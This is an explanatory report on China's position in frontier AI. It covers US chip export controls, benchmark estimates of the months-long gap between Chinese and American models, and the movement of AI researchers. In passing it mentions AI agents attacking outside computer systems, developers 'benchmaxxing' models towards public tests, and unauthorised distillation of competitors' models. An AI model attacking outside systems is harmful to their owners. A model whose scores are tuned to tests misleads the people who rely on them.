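# China's place in frontier AI, the movement of AI researchers, and the limits of national control

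## What a government can control in AI, and why a close rival matters

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the strongest of them. Chinese companies trail by "several months or more", as Chan (2026), a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April. The US government tries to preserve that lead, mainly by keeping the most advanced chips out of China. Some American lawmakers and AI companies also want rules that would make the technology safer at home, even if they slow development somewhat. Both efforts depend on how much of AI one country can control while another is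 close behind it.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. To train it, a developer runs huge quantities of text, code and images through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the weights to make the network better at predicting its data. Further training makes the network able to follow instructions and work through problems in steps, and the end result is a file of numbers.

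*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists compute, data and algorithms as the technical inputs to AI development, and adds the skilled people who combine them. Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's US company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Luong (2026) collected these figures in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

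Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the finished model, on four properties that bear on whether a government could regulate it.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can the holder shut others out? | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can a regulator measure it? | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
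| Do only a few suppliers exist? | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the judgements of authors who see promise in governing AI through compute. They concede that their focus on deep learning, a branch of AI that needs especially large amounts of compute, biases the analysis in that direction. Still, the high ratings for compute are easy to defend. Officials can count chips, and a data centre of the type that trained GPT-4 probably draws more than 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

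Data gives a government much less to control. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that American and Chinese companies do their initial training largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content. Later training needs more specialised data, but Chinese laboratories buy it. Money is easy to count but hard to withhold from the largest companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has secured a $29.6 billion syndicated loan towards capital spending of up to $70 billion, the Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. Startups are worse off, and Chan lists limited capital and limited chips among their constraints.

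Algorithms, the methods for building and training a network, spread through published papers. The Chinese company DeepSeek devised a way for a model to handle long texts with less computation, and its competitor Zhipu adopted it. But papers leave out some tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. When thousands of chips run in parallel for long periods, Luong explains, some inevitably fail, so engineers have to design the system to keep a local fault from ruining a training run worth millions of dollars. Someone who has kept such a run going probably knows a good deal that no published method contains. Companies guard this knowledge as a trade secret, but employees can resign and take it with them.

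The finished file of weights can also cross borders. Developers of closed models keep the file and let customers use the model only over the internet, but anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Airbnb's customer service agent, for instance, relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, and Airbnb does not have to pay Alibaba a subscription to use them.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. It can be done with a closed model's answers, and it does not require chips, model weights or employees to cross a border. DeepSeek used the step-by-step reasoning of its own R1 model to train a set of smaller models that cost less to run. The practice becomes contentious when a company does it to a competitor without permission. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing so on a large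 scale.

### Three conditions for an effective control

An export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. The best-known example in AI dates from October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

The reasoning behind such a rule applies equally to controls on companies or people. A control works to the extent that what it restricts is scarce, is held by the controlling country or its allies, and would take the rival a long time to replace. Withholding something achieves little if a third country can supply it, and if the rival can build its own within a year, the control delays the rival by about a year. Using a control also tends to shorten that delay, because cutting off a supply gives the rival a strong reason to invest in a substitute.

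Advanced chips came close to meeting all three conditions when the American controls began. A chip can do only so much work per second, and whoever has it can stop others from using it. Sastry and colleagues report that in 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades to develop and which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

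The third condition now looks weaker. Nvidia, the American chip designer, had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41% of it, according to figures Chan cites. Chinese factories still have to make their best chips on older machines, which spoils more of each batch and raises the cost per chip. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Overall, he judges that the controls slow China in the near term, are unlikely to stop it in the long run, and have probably spurred its effort to do without American suppliers. Restricting who can own chips also leaves a gap, because a company barred from buying a chip may be able to rent one in another country.

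Model weights are hard to control once a developer has published them, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues compare the problem with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Control is easier before publication, because few companies can produce a frontier model and each can keep its weights on guarded servers. It then depends on how well the companies guard those servers, since a single successful theft is enough to lose control of the weights.

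A government can only partly control where AI researchers work. Like a chip, a researcher can work in only one place at a time, and a government can grant or refuse a visa. But the important researchers are hard to identify, because citation counts vary by field and favour older scientists, and civil liberties rightly limit what a democracy may do even to those it can identify. The supply is also not confined to one country and its allies. By Chan's account, Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. And a researcher who changes employer brings know-how to the new laboratory while former colleagues keep theirs, so the move spreads knowledge, whereas moving a chip only transfers computing power.

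Beijing can also restrict exports that the United States needs. China supplies rare earths, which are used in precision-guided missiles and drones. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Washington's main difficulty is holding China back in AI without provoking further limits on those exports. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

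### China's developers and Beijing's aims

A control that targets Chinese AI companies by name would have to cover many of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek is the best known, thanks to the efficient R1 model it released in January 2025. Moonshot AI, of Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its K3.1 Pro was the highest-placed Chinese model on a widely used index of benchmark scores in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen, from which other developers had built over 100,000 derivative models by March 2026. Not all Qwen models are open. Alibaba offers the preview of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, only by subscription, according to OhmyNews's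 *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Zhipu, which began at Tsinghua University and is also called Z.ai, makes the GLM models. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to special licensing rules, in January 2025, but it has kept releasing models. ByteDance runs Doubao, which was processing 180 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day by June 2026, though its chief executive, Liang Rubo, concedes that its models trail the foreign leaders. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, is one of several newcomers from other industries. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens their arrival to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch.

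The government's main statement of what it wants from these companies is the "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025 by China's cabinet, the State Council (2025). It calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, and China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035. The policy also backs domestic chips and stock options to keep talented staff, and encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. Chan concludes that Chinese policymakers seek broad use of AI rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people across all kinds of mental work. But DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk of AGI, and the South China Morning Post interprets the policy's emphasis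 on foundational capabilities as a sign of ambitions beyond immediate applications. Luong leaves open whether China prefers focusing on broad use or has adapted to a shortage of chips. She argues that American controls on the chips that train frontier models do little to limit AI in factories and logistics, where open-weight models need less compute and everyday use generates new data.

### What a close rival changes

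Suppose a new American law halves the speed at which American companies improve their models, while Chinese companies carry on as before. A three-year lead would last six years, and a seven-month lead would last fourteen months. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months, where *s* is the fraction of their old speed that American companies keep. A fixed delay does less damage. If the law instead held each new model back for three months of safety testing, a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to four months and stay there.

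A country with a lead of years has time to write a rule, watch how it works and correct it. If the lead is only months, a rule that binds only domestic firms may soon leave the most capable model in the hands of a company outside its reach. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. He returned to it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. He proposed slowing the development of AI and suggested that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote, in a passage that Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Most estimates put that lead at less than a year, which helps explain why he asks for tighter chip controls in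 the same essay. President Trump opposes slowing down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

The arithmetic above assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed if American ones slowed down, which may well be wrong. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker methods to steal. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how much China's speed depends on American work.

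Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. He considers this a lead of several years, far more secure than the few months that separate the best models, and so argues that the United States has room to slow down. He thinks the lead in models matters little as long as a foreign state could steal the weights or copy the methods overnight, which the leading companies are not on course to prevent without help.

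## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Parrack puts the best Chinese models a "few months" behind the best American ones. Other estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to nine months, and some analysts give a percentage instead. The estimates vary partly because the gap itself changes, and a single strong release can change the standings overnight. Much of the remaining variation comes from which tests analysts use and whether they measure the gap in months or points.

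### Months and points

A score gap is the difference between the two countries' best scores on the same date. If the best American model scores 60 and the best Chinese model scores 50, the score gap is 10 points. A time lag is how many months ago the leading country first reached the other country's current best score. If an American model first scored 50 seven months ago, the time lag is seven months.

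The score gap equals the time lag multiplied by the rate at which the leader has been improving. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

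Suppose a country trails the leader by twelve months while the leader gains 6 points a year, so the score gap is 6 points. The leader then speeds up to 14 points a year, but the follower speeds up even more and cuts the lag to seven months. The score gap is now 14 × 7/12, or about 8 points. The lag has shrunk by five months while the score gap has grown by about two points, so it is accurate to report either that the follower is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

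Converting between points and months is imprecise because companies release models at intervals and the best score rises in jumps. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been, on average, four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones. At a steady 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal nearly seven months.

### Epoch's record since 2023

Epoch's index uses item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. A student's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch treats AI models as the students. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains that the method estimates each model's capability and, for each test, the capability needed to score 50% and how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The method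 chooses the values that best predict all the recorded scores. Two models can therefore appear on the same scale even if they have not taken all the same tests.

Every model that has topped the index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. At the end of 2025 the leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored about 145, about 9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154. OpenAI's o3 had already passed 145 in April, which put the Chinese models about eight months behind.

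These figures have sizeable margins of error. The confidence interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, is just over 4 points wide, and the American frontier takes three to four months to gain that much. A lag of seven months on this index could easily be six or eight.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is an office of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and reported in May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

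CAISI gave the model nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To compare it with other models, CAISI then fitted a simpler version of the exam method to results for 35 models on 16 tests, giving each field equal weight. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

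p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI rescales capability scores so that every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% success rate means odds of 9 to 1.

GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation, scored about 1,260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12.5, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 12.5 times as good. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time. Dividing its odds of 9 by 12.5 gives 0.72, and odds of 0.72 to 1 mean a success rate of 0.72/1.72, or about 42%. Allowing for the margins of error on both scores, the answer lies between roughly 37% and 47%. (In a later report CAISI describes the scale as 400 points for a tenfold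 change in odds. On that slightly different rounding the answer is 39%.)

The same gap in capability produces a smaller difference in scores on easier tasks than on harder ones. The formula gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a success rate of 89% on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, and about 7% on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time. If most questions in a test are easy for both models, their scores will be close even though one is much more capable.

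The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field, which is only approximately true. CAISI's results by test show where DeepSeek V4 Pro was close and where it wasn't:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
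| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, but falls far behind both American models in the last three rows. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, Kimi scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

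By the summer the lag looked two months shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Zhipu's June release level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. However, its table of results has no test of abstract reasoning, one of the fields in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst, so the change of tests may account for some of the difference.

### Gaps of two or three per cent

The gap can look trivial when measured as a percentage. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, described it as "effectively closed". In March the best American model led by 2.7%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), and models from the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

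The 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports ratings of 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Arena uses the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A 39-point lead therefore means that visitors would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings has no meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change 2.7% to 1.6% but leave all the predictions the same.

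A 56% preference is still a small lead, so Arena supports the view that the two countries' models are nearly equal at giving answers that visitors like, mostly to requests that both models can handle. Visitors rarely set a task that takes hours or check whether a long piece of code works, and CAISI found the largest differences on demanding tasks like these.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also measures the gap as a percentage. It put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The 3% figure appears to come from LiveBench, a public ranking on which V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

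This scale has a natural zero, but it also has a ceiling of 100, so the leading models' scores bunch together as they approach it. V4.1 Flash fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's model 16.6, which makes V4.1 Flash's shortfall 14% larger. At 83, the leaders still have room to improve, so the ceiling probably doesn't explain the gap's whole fall from 15% to 3%, and DeepSeek must have gained ground on these particular tests. Other tests rank even the Chinese models in a different order. Some of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors score higher than it does on the composite index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Only three Chinese models made LiveBench's top 15, with V4.1 Flash sixth.

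### The dispute over Kimi K3

The strongest claim that China had caught up came on July 16, 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Moonshot published results on 35 tests. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old.

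Outside rankings were nearly as favourable. Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It ranked first in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Fable 5. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026) also reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, third behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

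Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce took up his argument in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

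His case is strong on the Artificial Analysis index, where scaling01 found that American models had first reached Kimi K3's score 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. But agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. Moonshot's own selection of tests leans in a similar direction, since 24 of the 35 cover agent tasks or interpreting images. It includes no test of long documents and little serious mathematics.

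For a broader measure, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index from early Epoch results and some that Moonshot had reported. The estimate was 155.5, with a range of about 154 to 158. This put Kimi K3 between two American models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the frontier. Comparing the two countries' trend lines instead of individual models gave a gap of 6.1 months. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the unofficial score sits exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. He thought Kimi K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical use and that, after correcting for this, its performance was about what one might have expected from a model of its size.

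The same analyst, assessing the same model in the same week, got a lag of about six weeks from one index and about five months from another. The second figure seems the better guide to general capability, because Epoch's method relies less on hand-chosen weights and accounts for each test's difficulty. The estimate is still preliminary, and its use of Moonshot's own results probably favours Kimi K3 if anything. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government test of the model's hacking skills, also found it well behind recent American models.

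These lags all measure how long ago American models were at China's present level. Governments may care more about how long China will need to reach America's present level. That time is the score gap divided by China's rate of improvement, and it will be longer than the backward lag if China is improving more slowly than the United States. In April Anthropic launched a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations, and scaling01 estimates its score at 161. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, China would need nearly five months to gain the missing 5.5 points. It would then match Mythos Preview in December 2026, more than eight months after that model's launch. The trend for China as a whole puts the date at March 2027, eleven months after the launch.

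The gap matters little to many customers. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven American and Chinese models to build the same online coffee shop, and most of the shops worked perfectly. Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91 and Fable 5 for $48.99, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Ben Cera, founder of the San Francisco startup Polsia, cut his company's AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax of Shanghai. He said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem, which suggests that he notices a difference in quality but can't justify paying ten times as much for it.

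### The gap at the end of 2026

The day after Kimi K3's launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building newer systems, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which could restore some of the American lead. Both companies had begun releasing those models by early September. By late November, the best public model on the Artificial Analysis index was Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

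A gap of 18 points is 28% of the leader's score, whereas Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3% that same autumn. Some of the 28% reflects better American models, and some comes from a change in the index, because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one of how often a model makes things up. That change is also why Kimi K3.1 Pro could score ten points less in November than Kimi K3 had in July. The lower score therefore doesn't show a decline, and the July and November standings don't show how much the gap grew.

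Estimates in months changed less. In September the software organisation Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Heffernan cites an estimate of 6.5 months by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, based on its analysis of Epoch's index. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also gives 6.5 months, probably from the same analysis, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

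Tom's Hardware's own figure of up to nine months is partly a forecast, which assumes that tighter rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers. The article also cites Epoch as placing Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 "in intelligence". The Epoch analysis with that figure, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured only hacking skills.

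Chinese experts disagree about how far China trails. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily, a state-run newspaper, that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. The longest lag Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, which contradicts his first figure. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable to American ones in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools, which fits CAISI's results.

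Together, the general measures suggest that Chinese models were about six or seven months behind at the end of 2026, though the evidence is compatible with a gap of four to nine months.

### How far to trust the numbers

One reason to doubt CAISI's findings is that it works for the US government, which is one of the competitors. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List, and it announced its first report on DeepSeek under a headline about ["Shortcomings and Risks"](). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap in the spring while CAISI's chart showed a widening one.

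There are still good reasons to take CAISI's results seriously. It chose its tests before seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. It also publishes findings that favour Chinese developers. In its first report CAISI judged DeepSeek's models worse on both cost and performance, but in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The strongest reason is that Epoch, which is not a government body, found an average lag within about a month of CAISI's figure. The claim that the gap is widening has much less support. Outsiders also can't rerun PortBench, so they have to take those scores on trust.

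Private tests exist because developers can train a model towards public ones. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, defines "benchmaxxing" as focusing so much on test sets that a model's real-world performance differs meaningfully from its scores. Chinese models do tend to score lower when someone other than the developer picks the tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek reported, but CAISI's tests put the lag at eight months. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8. This doesn't prove that either company trained on the tests, because a developer can get the same result honestly by reporting the tests on which its model happens to do well. American companies have the same incentive.

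Test settings also affect the measured gap. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro at its maximum level of reasoning and GPT-5.5 at a very high one, so the scores show what each model can do at its best, not what a customer gets at an ordinary price. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than its American competitors, so the lag would be longer in a comparison at equal computing cost. CAISI's cost comparison also suggests this, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model, scored 749, not far below V4 Pro's 800. On the other hand, in the GLM-5.2 assessment CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off. The public gets versions that refuse more requests, so for ordinary users the gap, especially in hacking, may be smaller than the scores imply.

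Public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released. Interconnects estimates that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. The internal lag, between the best models inside each country's laboratories, is the public lag plus the time American companies hold a model back, minus the time Chinese companies do. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although scaling01 cautions that it may not have been the final one. If six weeks were typical and Chinese companies released models immediately, a public lag of five months would mean an internal lag of about six and a half. The public lag is the right measure for comparing what customers can buy, but the internal lag, which outsiders can only guess at, matters more for judging who will first develop a dangerous capability.

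### What every method supports

The best American model leads on every broad index of capability. Chinese models have taken first place only on narrower rankings, such as Arena's votes on web pages, and Kimi K3 did not lead overall even on the index most favorable to it. But no measurement from 2026 shows the United States ahead by years, or even by one full year in released models. The lag varies widely by task. It is close to zero for exam-style mathematics and science and for simple websites, and longest for unfamiliar software work, abstract puzzles and hacking.

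The methods give different answers on whether China is catching up. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell steeply during 2026, CAISI's chart showed the gap widening up to the spring, and Kimi K3 fell on the existing trend line for Chinese models. Each estimate has a margin of error of a month or more, so a change from seven months to six would be hard to detect.

That uncertainty matters for any rule that shortens the lead. The three-month testing delay considered earlier would leave the United States six months ahead if the true lag is nine months, but only one month ahead if it is four.

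## Where leading AI researchers train and work

How long the American lead lasts depends partly on where the best AI researchers choose to work. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, reports that far more of them worked in the United States than in China in 2022, but that China had more by 2025. Ma and Yang also find that the United States still gains many more researchers from other countries than it loses, and that Chinese graduates are a large part of that gain. Both findings depend on how Ma and Yang define a leading researcher and determine where each one comes from.

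### Counting researchers through one conference

There is no register of the world's AI researchers, so analysts look at who publishes at the NeurIPS conference, which accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives each year. They trace where each author earned an undergraduate degree, went to graduate school and now works. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in the United States, devised the method and first applied it to the 2018 conference (MacroPolo 2019). It then built its Global AI Talent Tracker using data from the 2019 and 2022 conferences. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Ma and Yang have continued the series at Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment.

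According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, staff drew a random sample of accepted papers, 175 for 2019 and 186 for 2022, and looked up their authors (675 and 867 people) on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. An author's origin is the country where they earned their first degree, regardless of citizenship. Their place of work is the country where they are now, so someone in the American office of Tencent, a Chinese internet company, counts as working in the United States. Doctoral students count as working in the country of their university.

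Kaiming He, for example, took his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate in Hong Kong, then joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, whose central idea appears in nearly all generative AI models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. In those years he would have counted as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, although his employer was American. He is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so he would count as one working in the United States.

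MacroPolo preferred conference papers to citation counts because citations favour surveys of other people's work, and groups of authors can inflate their counts by citing one another. If anything, this choice favours the United States, since studies based on citations tend to give China a substantially larger share of AI research.

The weakness of the early editions was their small samples. MacroPolo put the margin of error at 7 percentage points, and it was larger for subgroups. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, or 40%. Their data came from OpenReview, the NeurIPS submission website, where researchers enter their own education and jobs. AI coding tools helped process the entries, and people checked the results (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). In a sample this large, chance should move the shares by only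 about a point. But unlike the earlier samples, this one isn't random, because it leaves out everyone without a complete profile.

### How the shares changed

In 2019 the United States had more than five times as many of these researchers as China. The table gives MacroPolo's figures for 2019, as reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and Ma and Yang's figures for the two later years. Some of the later figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* and the raw counts in Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work there.

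| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese retention rate | 37% | 57% | 69% |

MacroPolo's original figures for 2022 were slightly different, with 42% of researchers working in the United States and 28% in China. Ma and Yang's comparison uses 3,153 authors from that year instead of 867, which probably explains the difference.

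The Economist did its own count for 2025, applying MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers by nearly 4,000 researchers. It found 37% of the researchers at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. China's five-point lead could be due to chance in a sample of that size, but it is close to the six-point lead that Ma and Yang found in a much larger sample. La Nación carries The Economist's article in Spanish as *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*.

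The two studies differ more on origins. The Economist found that 51% of authors had first degrees from China, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, while Ma and Yang found 57%. The margin of error for 600 papers is about 4 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps authors with Chinese degrees are more likely to have complete OpenReview profiles, in which case Ma and Yang overstate China's share somewhat.

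### Why China's share rose

China's share can rise because its universities produce more of the world's leading researchers or because more of those researchers stay. Ma and Yang's figures allow a rough calculation of how much each contributed. The share of all authors who took a first degree in China and now work there is

share with Chinese first degrees × Chinese retention rate.

In 2022, 1,460 of the 3,153 traced authors had Chinese first degrees, or 46.3%. In 2025 it was 5,903 of 10,280, or 57.4%. Combining each year's output with each year's retention rate gives four results:

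| | Retention of 57% (2022) | Retention of 69% (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 46.3% with Chinese first degrees (2022) | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| 57.4% with Chinese first degrees (2025) | 32.7% | 39.6% |

The change in the output of graduates alone would have raised the share by 6.3 points, from about 26% to 33%, and the change in retention alone would have raised it by 5.6 points, to 32%. Together they raised it by about 13 points. The remaining 1.3 points arise because the higher retention rate applied to a larger pool of graduates. Researchers who took their first degree elsewhere add about one point to the 2025 figure, which brings it to the published 40.6%. The same calculation for 2019 to 2022 also divides the rise about equally between output and retention, though it compares samples of very different sizes.

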